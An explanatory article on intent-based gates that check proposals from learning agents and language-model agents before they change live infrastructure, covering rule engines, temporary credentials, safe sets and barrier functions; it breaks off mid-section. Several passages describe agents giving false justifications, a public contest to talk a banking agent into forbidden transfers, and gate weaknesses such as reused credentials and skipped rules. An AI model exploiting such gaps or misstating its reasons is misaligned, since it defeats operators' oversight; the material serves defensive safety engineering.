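# Intent-based gating for safe exploration: training reinforcement learning agents on live infrastructure

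## Why train on a live system, and what a gate is meant to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and observing the results. It suits tasks where many small decisions add up over time. Infrastructure has many such tasks, such as choosing how far to tilt a mobile antenna, how cold to run the water in a cooling plant, or which servers to switch off at night. But the agent makes mistakes as it learns, and on a live system a mistake can cut off customers or wreck a machine.

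Intent-based gating is one response to this problem. The agent cannot change the system directly and can only submit a structured description of a proposed change, called an intent, to a separate component, the gate. The gate checks the intent against written limits, such as a maximum temperature or a list of servers that nobody may delete, and either carries out the change or rejects it. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have built similar components called "shields" and "safety filters".

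### How an agent learns

*Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021) addresses a typical problem for the telecoms company Ericsson, which is how to set the vertical tilt of antennas in a mobile network. Tilting an antenna down gives a stronger signal over a smaller area and less interference with neighbouring cells, but tilting it too far leaves some phones with no usable signal.

An agent's *state* is its picture of the situation at a given moment, here the current tilt plus 15 to 45 measurements such as coverage and congestion. An *action* is one of three moves: tilt up a step, tilt down a step, or leave the antenna alone. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, here combining coverage, capacity and signal quality. The *policy* is the agent's learned rule for choosing an action in each state. Nobody tells the agent which tilt was correct. Bista explains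 in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that this separates the method from supervised learning, where every training example comes with its answer.

The agent does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the return, a sum over all future rewards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At 0 only the next reward matters, while near 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Bista's example is a drone that serves as a flying mobile mast. Staying above a crowd earns it high rewards until its battery dies, while leaving to recharge loses reward now but earns more in the long run. The agent has to learn this to reach a good policy.

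Finding out requires exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. The simplest method is to take the action that currently looks best most of the time and pick at random with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and the agent makes one decision every five minutes, it picks at random about 29 times a day. Some of those picks will be bad, and the agent needs them to learn. If it has never tilted an antenna too far, it has no evidence of its own about how far is too far. Bad picks do no harm in a video game, but on a working network, as Bista points out, a controller cannot overload the system on purpose to see what happens.

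### Why anyone would leave the simulator

The usual solution is to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 25 specialists who train agents to defend computer networks. It explains that agents train in simulators because the real network matters to its owners and the agent has to learn from "mistakes".

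An agent trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors. The sim-to-real gap is the loss in performance when a policy moves from simulation to the real system. For mobile networks, the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) lists many causes, including radio conditions, traffic patterns, user movement, quirks of particular hardware and protocol implementations, and delays. Detailed simulators are expensive to run and may still miss how control loops on a live network interfere with one another.

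The size of the gap varies a lot. *CALF* (2026) measured it on a toy problem, in which an agent keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart while its observations and commands travel over a network. The top score is 500. A policy trained in an ordinary simulator scored 495 in that simulator and 92 over a poor real Wi-Fi link. Adding network effects to the training raised the score over the same link to 378. So a better simulator can recover most of the loss if its builders know what to add.

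That proviso is hard to meet. *Sim2Signal* (Lavoe, Yao and Mohanty, 2026) tested 18 methods for closing the gap between simulation and reality in traffic-signal control, across 33 versions of that gap. A method that helped with one version could fail on another, except when the gap came from how signals carried out commands. The best methods generally estimated what the gap had changed, which in practice requires data from real roads.

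The best-known evidence from a service with real users comes from *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019). The team ran a public website that streamed live television and randomly assigned each viewing session to one of several algorithms for choosing how heavily to compress the video. Pensieve, which had learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, stalled 0.17% of the time, against 0.19% for a simple rule based on how much video the viewer had in reserve, but it delivered a worse picture. Yan and colleagues concluded that it did not outperform the simple rule. Their own algorithm, Fugu, used a predictor trained on the site's actual traffic. It stalled 0.12% of the time and had the best picture of all. This is good evidence for learning from real data but weaker evidence for letting an agent explore, because Fugu's predictor learned from records of past transmissions and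 did not need to try risky actions.

Existing records only cover actions that somebody has already taken, so finding out what a new action would do on a particular system requires trying it there. Hicks and colleagues note that an agent trained on a real production network, with real users and attackers, would face no gap between the virtual network and the real one, though a poor choice of reward or measurements would hurt it just as much as before. In *Real-DRL*, Mao and Cai (2025) let an agent learn on a physical four-legged robot partly to deal with "unknown unknowns", conditions that nobody thought to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on the reactions of live users and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor trains on real users because they are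 harder to simulate than computers.

Operators of heavy equipment are more cautious. Learning on hardware takes time and wears out equipment, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that it still needs human oversight and physical safeguards. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for the liquid cooling of supercomputers, calls early development on the live machine too risky and plans several stages of testing before an agent controls even a non-critical part of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live cooling trials in two commercial buildings, where engineers trained the agent offline because exploring a live building is expensive and unsafe. The agent they installed still explored a little. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes an earlier cooling controller that started with little or no prior knowledge and learned how a large commercial data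 centre behaves through random exploration within safe bounds.

In practice, the agent behind a gate will usually have learned what it can elsewhere and still have something to learn on the live system. The live system is the infrastructure that real users or equipment depend on while the agent acts.

### Two things called "intent"

The word "intent" came into this field from network management, where it has a different meaning. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), published by the Internet Research Task Force as RFC 9315, defines intent as a set of goals and outcomes for a network, expressed "without specifying how to achieve or implement them". A human operator supplies the intent and the network determines the steps. One example is "Ensure VPN services have path protection at all times", which means that private connections over a shared network must always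 have a backup route. "Configure a given interface with an IP address" is not an intent because it is an instruction about a device, and a firewall rule is not an intent either.

The newer sense of "intent" comes from work on agents built on large language models. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, observe that many such agents send commands directly to cloud services, and suggest that the agent instead produce a proposal for something else to validate. This proposal, the intent, is a record of the type of action, the target, the parameters and a justification. In one example, the agent proposes terminating a particular server, with memory exhaustion as the justification. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, bases a reference design for company IT on the same principle, that an AI component may propose a change but may not make one without validation.

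RFC 9315 would not count "terminate this server" as an intent, because it is a specific step, much closer to the device configuration that the RFC rules out. The two kinds of intent also have different sources and roles. Suppose an operator has declared that VPN services must always have a backup route, and the agent proposes to switch off link 7 to save power. The operator's declaration sets a limit, and the gate checks the agent's proposal against it. If link 7 is some customer's only backup, the gate refuses. From here on, "intent" alone means the agent's proposal, and "operator intent" means the RFC's kind.

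### Damage and poor performance

Infrastructure damage means harm to equipment, data or service. For equipment, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that exceeding a robot arm's torque limit even once can permanently ruin the hardware. For data, He and Yu (2026) give the example in *OpenKedge* of an agent that deletes an "unused" database on which hidden workloads depend. Harm to service includes outages and severe disruption to normal traffic, which Hicks and colleagues warn a cyber-defence agent can cause while successfully keeping attackers out.

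Poor performance, by contrast, is a result worse than the system could have achieved, such as a higher electricity bill or a slightly blurred picture. Safe reinforcement learning measures the two separately. In the standard formulation that Kushwaha and colleagues set out, the agent maximises a reward while keeping one or more costs under a threshold. A cost might record each entry into an unsafe state. If the reward included these costs, the agent could accept a broken pump in exchange for a month of lower bills.

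The line between poor performance and damage is usually easy to draw for equipment and data. It is harder to draw for service, which degrades gradually. Nikou and colleagues use "safety" to mean keeping a network's performance indicators within bounds, so a cell with weak coverage can already count as unsafe. A workable rule is that bad service becomes damage at a threshold the operator sets in advance, for example when users lose their connection. The threshold cannot be too strict, because an exploring agent that is never free to do badly will learn nothing. A gate that refused every inferior action would also have to know the best policy already.

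### The argument for gating

The hope behind intent-based gating, as Nikou and colleagues express it, is that operators' safety intents define the boundaries within which the agent "may be free to explore". They wrote this about antenna tilt and tested their system only on a simulated network, but the idea carries over to any infrastructure. The full argument has five premises.

1. **Every change passes through the gate.** If this fails, the agent has some other route to the system, perhaps a forgotten password, and the gate never sees the change.
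2. **The gate knows the true state of the system and the effect of the action.** If this fails, the gate approves the shutdown of a server that looks idle on an out-of-date reading and is in fact carrying traffic.
3. **The limits cover the harms that matter.** If this fails, every limit holds and a compressor still wears out early, because nobody wrote a limit on how often it may start and stop.
4. **An allowed action always remains.** If this fails, the temperature climbs while the gate refuses one proposal after another.
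5. **The agent can still learn what it needs.** If this fails, nothing breaks, but the refusals leave the agent with a policy no better than the controller it was supposed to replace.

Therefore the agent can explore the live system without causing damage.

Most of the safety argument rests on premises 1 to 3. If every change must pass through the gate, the gate assesses each one correctly, and the limits cover every harm worth avoiding, then no change the gate carries out does damage. Premise 4 is needed because refusing a change can also cause harm. For example, a cooling plant that receives no command for an hour may overheat. Premise 5 is needed because blocking every action would prevent the agent from doing damage but defeat the purpose of training it.

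Researchers who design these systems recognise these conditions too. In proving their guarantees for *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu explicitly assume that one component mediates every change and that the information it uses is complete, which is close to premises 1 and 2. Goujon likewise assumes a correct enforcement point on every path by which an agent could act. Neither design is about exploration, and the risk of running out of allowed actions appears more clearly in work on learning controllers. The agent in the two commercial buildings, for instance, hands control back to the ordinary building controls when none of its own actions is safe. Nikou and colleagues found that an operator's specification can leave no safe course of action, in which case they rewrite the specification.

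Exploration means trying actions with unknown results. This is compatible with Premise 2 because the gate needs much less information beforehand than the agent is trying to learn. For an antenna, the gate has to predict whether a tilt of 14 degrees would leave phones without a signal, but not whether 9 degrees or 10 serves the evening traffic better. How much room this leaves the agent depends on how far the useful discoveries lie from the limits.

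## How an intent is checked and carried out

Two designs that He and Yu published in 2026 cover every step from proposal to outcome. OpenKedge is a protocol for governing changes to shared systems. Sovereign Agentic Loops runs on the OpenKedge prototype and adds a check on the agent's stated reasons. The example at each step is the previous section's proposal to shut down a server because of memory exhaustion.

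### The intent and the snapshot

The agent knows the server as Node-A7x and enters that name as the target of its intent. He and Yu limit an intent to four fixed fields partly for security, because any instructions hidden in a web page or log file that the agent read would have far less room there than in a free-form command. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that also rewrites every request into a standard form before checking it, so that requests that differ only in the order of their content get the same decision.

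Sovereign Agentic Loops hides account numbers, network addresses and internal host names from the agent. It shows the agent a map that gives each machine a temporary alias, such as Node-A7x, but keeps the connections between machines intact. Only the gate can translate an alias back. He and Yu want this because the model may belong to a foreign company that should not learn the details of the infrastructure. The aliases could hinder an agent that learns, because if they changed from one day to the next, it could not recognise a server it had already tried switching off.

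The gate collects its own snapshot of the system's state rather than relying on the agent's account. For a server, the snapshot includes the services that depend on it and the traffic it is receiving. In one simulated case, an agent proposed deleting a server it had inferred was unused, but the dependency records showed that other services still relied on it. In another, an agent proposed shrinking a group of servers during peak traffic. OpenKedge rejected both proposals, although each command was well formed. A snapshot can go out of date before the gate acts on it, which is one way premise 2 can fail.

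### The rule check

The gate then checks the intent and the snapshot against the operator's rules. Both designs keep these rules in a separate program called a policy-as-code engine. "Policy" here means a written rule, not the policy that an agent learns. The engine reads its rules from text files, so a team can review or change one without rebuilding the gate. Sovereign Agentic Loops uses Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine, for rules such as a cap on how much of the system one change may affect. OpenKedge uses Cedar, a rule language from Amazon.

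One of the OpenKedge rules in Cedar comes from a prototype that tracks the operating status of businesses, such as whether a shop is open. An agent may not change a business's status if the owner has changed it within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. The trust score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliable the agent has been so far. A similar rule for servers would stop a new agent from undoing an engineer's repair within the first hour.

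InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* gives a longer example for Open Policy Agent. The policy refuses any change unless four conditions hold: the agent's role covers the environment, somebody has registered the plan, the plan is not for tearing infrastructure down, and it is a weekday during working hours. Even this short policy has problems. The article gives the working hours in UTC, but the code uses New York time, which is four or five hours behind. The code also recognises a teardown plan by the ending of its file name, so a registered plan with a different ending could delete just as much infrastructure.

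An engine also needs a way to combine rules that disagree. Cedar approves a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. An operator can therefore add a prohibition without reading the existing rules, because no permission can override it. The Cedar team has used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a model of the engine enforces both conditions, and it tests the working engine against that model. The proof doesn't cover the rules themselves. Users are responsible for writing rules that mean what they intend, and a correct engine would still apply the New York clock every time.

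Simple thresholds can express few of the rules that real teams use. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) took 49 rules from a public library for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, and tried to restate them as comparisons between one field and one value. Only 3 fitted. Allowing statements about every item in a list, such as a requirement that every piece of software come from an approved source, raised the number to 28. The others needed totals or more elaborate text matching. A full engine can express all 49, since the library was written for one, Open Policy Agent.

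People have to think of every rule in advance, which He and Yu list as a limitation of OpenKedge. *Sapien* (2026) tries to reduce this work by having a language model write rules for each task before the agent starts, based on the user's request and the documentation of the agent's tools. The gate then applies those rules to every action. These rules should be tighter than a general set, but the model may leave out a rule that a cautious engineer would have included.

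### The check on the justification

In Sovereign Agentic Loops, the gate checks an intent against the rules and also compares the agent's justification with telemetry, the live measurements from the system. He and Yu give the example of an agent that wants to shut down a machine because of "high CPU utilization" when telemetry shows its processor at 15% load. No rule forbids the shutdown, but the gate refuses it because the reason is false. In the running example, the gate would check how much memory Node-A7x is using.

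This check catches an agent acting on a mistaken belief, but not a harmful action whose justification is true. For example, Node-A7x may really be out of memory and also be the only machine that can process payments. In that case, only a rule or the dependency records can protect it.

The check also suits some agents better than others. A language model can write out a reason for each action, but the antenna agent in the previous section only picks one of three moves. The reason for an exploratory move would be "to find out what happens", which no measurement can disprove. To use this gate with a conventional reinforcement learning agent, an operator would have to drop the check or add a component that turned the agent's choice into a claim about the system, such as "this cell is congested".

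### When a check cannot finish

Sometimes the gate cannot reach a decision because the monitoring service is down or the agent has left a field blank. Sovereign Agentic Loops then refuses the action and records the refusal, which engineers call default deny or failing closed. Fatmi tested this behaviour by simulating timeouts and emergency stops 200 times, and the gate refused or postponed the action every time. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a gate for a simulated banking agent that members of the public tried to trick. The gate refused 173 requests only because they had missing or malformed fields.

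Refusal by default requires careful design, because rule engines do not always refuse when something goes wrong. If a rule produces an error, Cedar skips it and decides on the others. Its designers reasoned that an application with 100 working rules should not start refusing everything because the 101st has a mistake in it. But the skipped rule might be the one that forbids shutting down a server with live traffic. If the traffic figure is missing from the snapshot, that rule fails, and a general permission to manage servers lets the shutdown through. Cedar reports the error alongside its decision, so the gate around the engine can be programmed to refuse whenever an error is reported. Operators can also declare in advance which fields every request must contain, which lets Cedar find such faults in a rule before anyone relies on it.

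Open Policy Agent has a similar problem. The guide to its policy language shows a rule that should reject a user in the wrong location and report the user's name. If the name is missing, one way of writing the rule returns nothing, even though the location check doesn't depend on the name. A gate that approved whenever it received no objection would approve this request, so it is safer to require explicit approval.

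A checker can also give a wrong or garbled answer. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026), a follow-up to the two designs, uses seven separate checkers. A low-risk change needs three approvals and a high-risk one needs four, from checkers of different types. In a simulation with 200 garbled checker outputs, the group let nothing through, while a single checker with the power to approve would have let through 61. When the checkers disagree, the gate can pass the decision to a person.

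### The contract, the credential and the log

An approved intent becomes a contract, which He and Yu write as C = (a, r, t), where a is the permitted action, r is the resource and t is the time limit. A contract for the server Node-A7x might allow only its termination, within the next five minutes.

To enforce the contract, the gate obtains a temporary credential, the digital key a cloud service requires before it carries out a command. The prototypes run on Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which can issue keys with extra restrictions. According to AWS, these restrictions can only narrow what the underlying account may do. If, after approval, the agent tries to shut down a server the contract doesn't cover, AWS itself will reject the command.

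The time limit is harder to enforce. Sovereign Agentic Loops describes credentials that expire as soon as the action is complete, but AWS sessions for a role, the kind of account these keys come from, last at least 15 minutes. The gate has to enforce any shorter limit itself, by holding on to the key or by checking the clock before it forwards a command. This could matter a lot for exploration, because a contract names an action, a resource and a time but not a number of uses. An agent that held a key for resizing one group of servers might resize it many times in 15 minutes on a single approval.

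With ordinary access permissions, an administrator instead gives an account a list of actions it may take at any time. Fatmi writes that such systems govern who may act, "not whether a specific action instance should execute". An agent with permission to shut down servers can do so at three in the morning or at peak traffic, whether the server is a spare or processes payments. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue for deciding on each action as it comes up. After reviewing 89 sources, they still list enforcement at that moment and limits on the combined effect of many small actions as the main unsolved problems.

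He and Yu simulated 2,400 unsafe changes. Standing permissions stopped none of them, because the agent had permission to make them. They also left an average of 450 resources open to change, compared with one under a contract. Adding a rule check in front of standing permissions stopped 86% of the unsafe changes and let 336 through. The full system, with its group of checkers and temporary credentials, stopped all 2,400. He and Yu attribute the 336 to stale readings and missing information about dependencies. Their results also include 300 attempts to use an approval for a different action, resource or time, and the rule check refused none of these. Those attempts could account for most of the 336, and a narrow credential prevents this kind of misuse.

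The last step is to write a log entry containing the intent and its justification, the decision, the action, and fingerprints of the snapshot and the previous entry. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the data, so altering an old entry would break its link to the next one. An investigator can use the log to work out what changed and why the gate approved it. He and Yu also mention training agents on the reconstructed history, and a record of every refusal and the conditions at the time could be useful for that.

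### The formula and its assumptions

He and Yu state the central rule of Sovereign Agentic Loops as a formula. Let i be the intent, s the true state of the system and P the set of the operator's rules. The evaluation E equals 1 if the intent passes both the rule check and the check on its justification, and 0 otherwise. The gate's response X is then

$$X(i, s, P) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } E(i, s, P) = 1 \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

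Here a is the real command that corresponds to the intent, and ⊥ means that nothing happens. Under this formula, the action does not go ahead if the gate is unsure.

The safety theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. **Deterministic evaluation.** The same intent, state and rules always lead to the same decision.
2. **Deterministic execution.** An approved intent always becomes the same command.
3. **Closed execution.** Nothing can change the system except through the gate. He and Yu propose to secure this by giving only the gate the credentials needed to make changes.
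4. **Context completeness.** The snapshot contains everything needed to judge whether the intent is correct and safe.

The third and fourth are the counterparts of premises 1 and 2. Security engineers call the third complete mediation.

From these, He and Yu conclude that every action the gate carries out corresponds to an intent that evaluated to 1, that the actions reveal nothing about the hidden identities, and that the log is enough to reconstruct each action. Only the first conclusion concerns damage, and it follows almost directly from closed execution. If actions can only go through the gate, and the gate acts only when E equals 1, then every action must have had E equal to 1.

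The theorem guarantees that every action passed the checks, but not that actions that pass are harmless. Context completeness would help show that they are, but the proof never uses it, and none of the four assumptions requires the operator to have written the right rules. The theorem therefore doesn't support premise 3. It doesn't support premises 4 and 5 either, since a gate that refused every intent would satisfy all four assumptions.

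### What the test found

To test Sovereign Agentic Loops, He and Yu ran 10,000 intents for simulated cloud operations through the gate. Of these, 7,500 were routine and 2,500 were unsafe. He and Yu produced the unsafe ones by provoking a simulated language model into bad proposals. The rule check stopped 2,325 of the unsafe intents (93%). The other 175 broke no rule, but the telemetry contradicted their justifications. For example, overheating was given as the reason for an emergency evacuation of a cluster whose temperature was normal. The check on justifications stopped all 175, and the gate carried out all 7,500 routine intents.

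The checks added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds, and 95% of decisions took less than about 22. The rule check accounted for 6.8 milliseconds of the median, just over half. Delays for other gates range from about 2 milliseconds for Fatmi's to 53 for Uchibeke's. Delays this short would not matter for an agent that adjusts an antenna every five minutes, but they could be too long for a controller that has to react within a few milliseconds.

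The gate had no misses in 2,500 attempts, which at 95% confidence is compatible with any miss rate up to about 0.12%, or one unsafe intent in 830. If the attempts were independent, a gate with a miss rate of 0.12% would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 2,500. The antenna agent in the previous section made about 29 random moves a day. If every one of them were unsafe, a gate with that miss rate would let one through about once a month. The evidence for the check on justifications is weaker, because only 175 cases reached it. By the same calculation, its miss rate could be as high as 1.7%.

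These bounds hold only for intents like those in the test, which is a serious restriction. Each of the 2,500 intents broke a written rule or contradicted the telemetry, since otherwise the gate would have let it through. The test therefore contained no intent that obeyed every rule, gave a true reason and would still have caused damage. A gate could miss every intent of that kind and still score 100% on this test. The split between 93% and 7% also depends on which unsafe intents He and Yu chose to include.

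Human attackers provide a more varied test. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops this gate, offered a $5,000 prize to anyone who could talk the banking agent into a forbidden transfer. Under loose rules, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded, and under the strictest rules, none of 879 did. But the strictest rules permitted no actions and set a spending limit of zero, so the gate could not approve anything. The result is good evidence that persuading an agent is not enough to get a request past its gate, but it does little to show whether a gate can separate harmful requests from useful ones, which exploration requires.

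He and Yu did not train a learning agent behind either of their gates, so the claim that such a gate would make exploration safe is an inference from these results. The inference is reasonable for intents that the rules cover, because the gate applies the same checks whether a proposal comes from a language model's mistake or a learning agent's exploration. It is weaker for other intents. The 10,000 intents were a fixed collection, and most were routine. An exploring agent is likely to propose unusual changes more often, and as it learns, its proposals will depend on which earlier ones the gate allowed.

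## Which limits a gate can check, and how far ahead it must look

Premise 4 is that an allowed action always remains. The gates in the previous section do little to ensure this, because they check each intent only against the system's current state. An intent can pass that check and still lead to a state where every further choice breaks a limit. A gate can prevent this only by looking ahead, and how far it must look depends on what the limits refer to and how quickly the system responds.

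### Four kinds of limit

| What the limit refers to | Example | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| The action alone | Never delete a database | The intent |
| The current state | Never shrink a group of servers during peak traffic | The intent and a snapshot |
| The next state | Keep the server hall at or below 27 °C | A snapshot and a model that predicts what the action will do |
| The history | Start the compressor at most six times an hour | A record of past events, and often a model too |

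Premise 4 is easy to satisfy for limits on the action or the current state, because the agent can always do nothing, and doing nothing never deletes a database or shrinks a group of servers. It is harder to satisfy for limits on the next state, because a hall can overheat even if the agent leaves the fans alone. Limits on the history can also conflict with other limits. If the agent uses all six of its compressor starts in the first ten minutes and the hall then warms up, it must break either the limit on starts or the limit on temperature. To avoid this, the gate must keep some starts in reserve, which means refusing a start that breaks no rule at the time.

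A gate can usually check a limit on the history by adding a counter to the state, such as the number of starts in the past hour, instead of rereading the whole log. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a monitor for AI agents first called Pro2Guard, does this for a traffic rule. Once the light is green and the road ahead is clear, a self-driving car must start moving within ten seconds. The monitor starts a countdown when both conditions hold, cancels it if the car moves, and records a violation if time runs out.

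Operators can write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for the order and timing of events. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds gates for a large class of these rules, those where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps, such as "the backup must run within 24 hours". The rule "the backup must run eventually" falls outside this class because the backup could always still run later. A gate would never block an action under that rule, so an operator has to give it a deadline.

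### Hard limits, penalties and average costs

A gate enforces hard limits by blocking any action that fails its check. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports that most research on safe reinforcement learning uses softer methods. These methods discourage the agent from breaking a limit but do not prevent it.

The simplest way to discourage an agent from breaking a limit is to add a penalty to its reward. As with the broken pump in the first section, the agent may accept the penalty if it expects a large enough gain. Bista points out that the agent may also misjudge the value of a risky action. Raising the penalty helps with the first problem but not the second.

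A more careful method is the formulation from the first section that keeps costs under a threshold, known as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent's task, consisting of states, actions, rewards and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The constraint is a budget d for the total cost:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

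Here π is the policy, and J_r and J_c are the reward and the cost that the policy can expect to accumulate, with later amounts counting for less. The usual way to solve this, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, is to turn the budget into a price λ on cost:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \, (J_c(\pi) - d)$$

The penalty for each violation, λ, rises while the agent is over its violation budget and falls while it is under. Suppose the budget is zero, and a shortcut earns 2 extra points and causes one violation in each round of training. If λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 after every round with a violation, the agent keeps taking the shortcut for about 20 rounds, until λ reaches 2 and cancels the shortcut's gain. The method needs those 20 violations to find the right penalty. Bista adds that a penalty that reacts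 too quickly makes the agent overly cautious, and that the penalty can swing back and forth between too low and too high.

The budget also limits an average. Suppose it allows a server hall to spend an average of one minute a day above 27 °C. An agent that keeps the hall cool for 29 days and overheats it for half an hour on the thirtieth has met the budget, even though that half hour may have ruined the servers.

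These methods need no model of the system, because the agent learns from experience which actions to avoid. Krasowski and colleagues see potential for them where unsafe actions do no major damage. A gate with hard limits needs much more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) notes that when actions vary continuously, as a fan speed does, someone has to compute a safe region and a policy that keeps the agent inside it.

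*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small experiment in which an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava in a simulated grid. Without a gate, the agent learned to collect a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. With a gate, it fell in only a few times and reached a high reward early. The gate had a complete model of the grid, and the operator of a live system would not have a comparable model of that system.

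### The safe set

Krasowski and colleagues give definitions that make premise 4 precise. Let s be a state and a an action. The safety function φ(s, a) equals 1 if the gate can verify that a is safe in s, and 0 otherwise. The provably safe actions in a state are the ones that pass this check:

$$A_\varphi(s) = \{a : \varphi(s, a) = 1\}$$

The safe set S_φ contains every state that respects all the limits and has at least one provably safe action. An action passes the check only if every state it could lead to is also in S_φ, so the agent will still have a provably safe action to take next.

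By induction, a system that starts in the safe set S_φ can stay there. The initial state is in S_φ by assumption. If the state is still in S_φ after t steps, it has at least one provably safe action. The gate carries out such an action, and every state that could result is in S_φ, so the state is in S_φ after t + 1 steps. Each state along the way therefore respects the limits and has an allowed action, as premise 4 requires.

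The safe set is defined by actions that lead back into it, but a computer can still find it by elimination when the number of states is finite. It starts with all the states that respect the limits and repeatedly deletes any state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, until there is nothing left to delete. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to use safe sets in practice. The gate can compute such a set in advance and then check only whether an action stays in it. Or it can predict a limited number of steps ahead each time and require the prediction to end in a set that engineers already know to be safe.

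The proof assumes that the system starts in the safe set, that the gate has the true state, and that the gate's model makes predictions that cover everything the system might do. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant. It can be far simpler than the real system as long as its simplifications err on the side of caution, but that caution makes the gate refuse some harmless actions.

### A server hall with slow fans

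Suppose a server hall has a temperature limit of 27 °C and three fan levels. Low lets the temperature rise by 1 °C a minute, medium holds it steady and high lowers it by 0.5 °C a minute. Each choice takes effect one minute late. The hall starts at 25 °C with the fans on low, and the agent keeps choosing low to save electricity. A one-step check compares the temperature one minute from now with the limit.

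| Minute | Temperature | Change in force | Temperature a minute later | One-step check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 °C | +1 °C | 26 °C | Approves every choice |
| 1 | 26 °C | +1 °C | 27 °C | Approves every choice |
| 2 | 27 °C | +1 °C | 28 °C | Refuses every choice |

At minute 2 the hall is still within its limit, but no choice can keep it from reaching 28 °C, because the fans will stay on low for another minute. The check failed because it looked only at a minute that the agent's choice could not affect.

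To account for the delay, the correct test uses a state with two parts, the temperature T and the change c already in force. If the agent chooses a level that changes the temperature by u, the state goes from (T, c) to (T + c, u). A state is safe if T and T + c are both at most 27 °C. Every safe state has an allowed choice, because medium leads to (T + c, 0), which is also safe. At 26 °C with low in force, choosing low again would lead to 27 °C with another degree on the way, so the gate refuses low but allows medium and high. At 25 °C the gate still allows low.

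The gate only had to look one minute further, but slower equipment would require it to look further still. If the fans took five minutes to respond, the gate would have to add the new change to the five that had not yet taken effect. A gate that looks ahead by less than the delay will keep approving changes until it is too late to stay within the limit.

If the gate rejects low at 26 °C, it has to choose medium or high itself, because otherwise the fans stay on low. Under He and Yu's formula, a failed intent means that nothing happens, so the hall would overheat. Krasowski and colleagues point out that researchers commonly count "taking no action" as one of the actions, and a gate for a cooling plant should check it like any other.

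The margin must also cover effects the model leaves out. Suppose a burst of computing can add up to 0.3 °C a minute at any fan level. The gate must allow for this in both minutes, so T + c + u must stay at or below 26.4 instead of 27. It now blocks low at the start, when the hall is at 25 °C. At the edge of the new safe set, high is the only choice. If computing could add more than 0.5 °C a minute, even high could not stop the temperature from rising, and the safe set would be empty. No rule about fans could then satisfy premise 4, and the operator would have to give the gate another option, such as moving work to a different hall.

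Bista describes a test that slows the system down before it reaches the edge. A control barrier function h measures the remaining margin, and each step may use up at most a fraction η of it:

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \eta)\, h(x_t)$$

For the hall without bursts, let the margin h be 27 minus the temperature minus the change currently in force, which is 1 at the start. If η is 0.5, the margin must be at least 0.5 after the next choice. Low would reduce the margin to 0 and medium would keep it at 1, so this gate refuses low a minute earlier than it needs to. With η at 1, the test matches the safe-set test. A smaller η gives more protection against an imperfect model but leaves the agent less room to explore.

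For many systems, nobody can write equations as simple as these. An alternative is to train a neural network, called a safety critic, to predict when the system will become unsafe. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) estimates whether the system will stay safe over a fixed number of steps, and the gate changes the agent's action as little as possible to keep that estimate positive. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to judge whole sequences of actions, because an earlier method looked only one or a few steps ahead. Their method made training considerably safer in simulated navigation tasks without hurting performance.

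When a learned critic replaces the conformant model, the guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. *ProSh* (2025) acknowledges this and leaves for future work a margin that would ensure safety early in training, when an exploring agent needs the gate most.

### How small risks add up

A gate that refuses every action with any chance of harm may refuse nearly everything. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested such a gate on a small grid with slippery floors and a pit, where it allowed 2% of the choices of an agent that ignored safety. The alternative is a probabilistic gate, which accepts a small risk.

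A small risk for each action can become a large one over time. If every action has an independent chance p of causing a violation, the chance of at least one violation in n actions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

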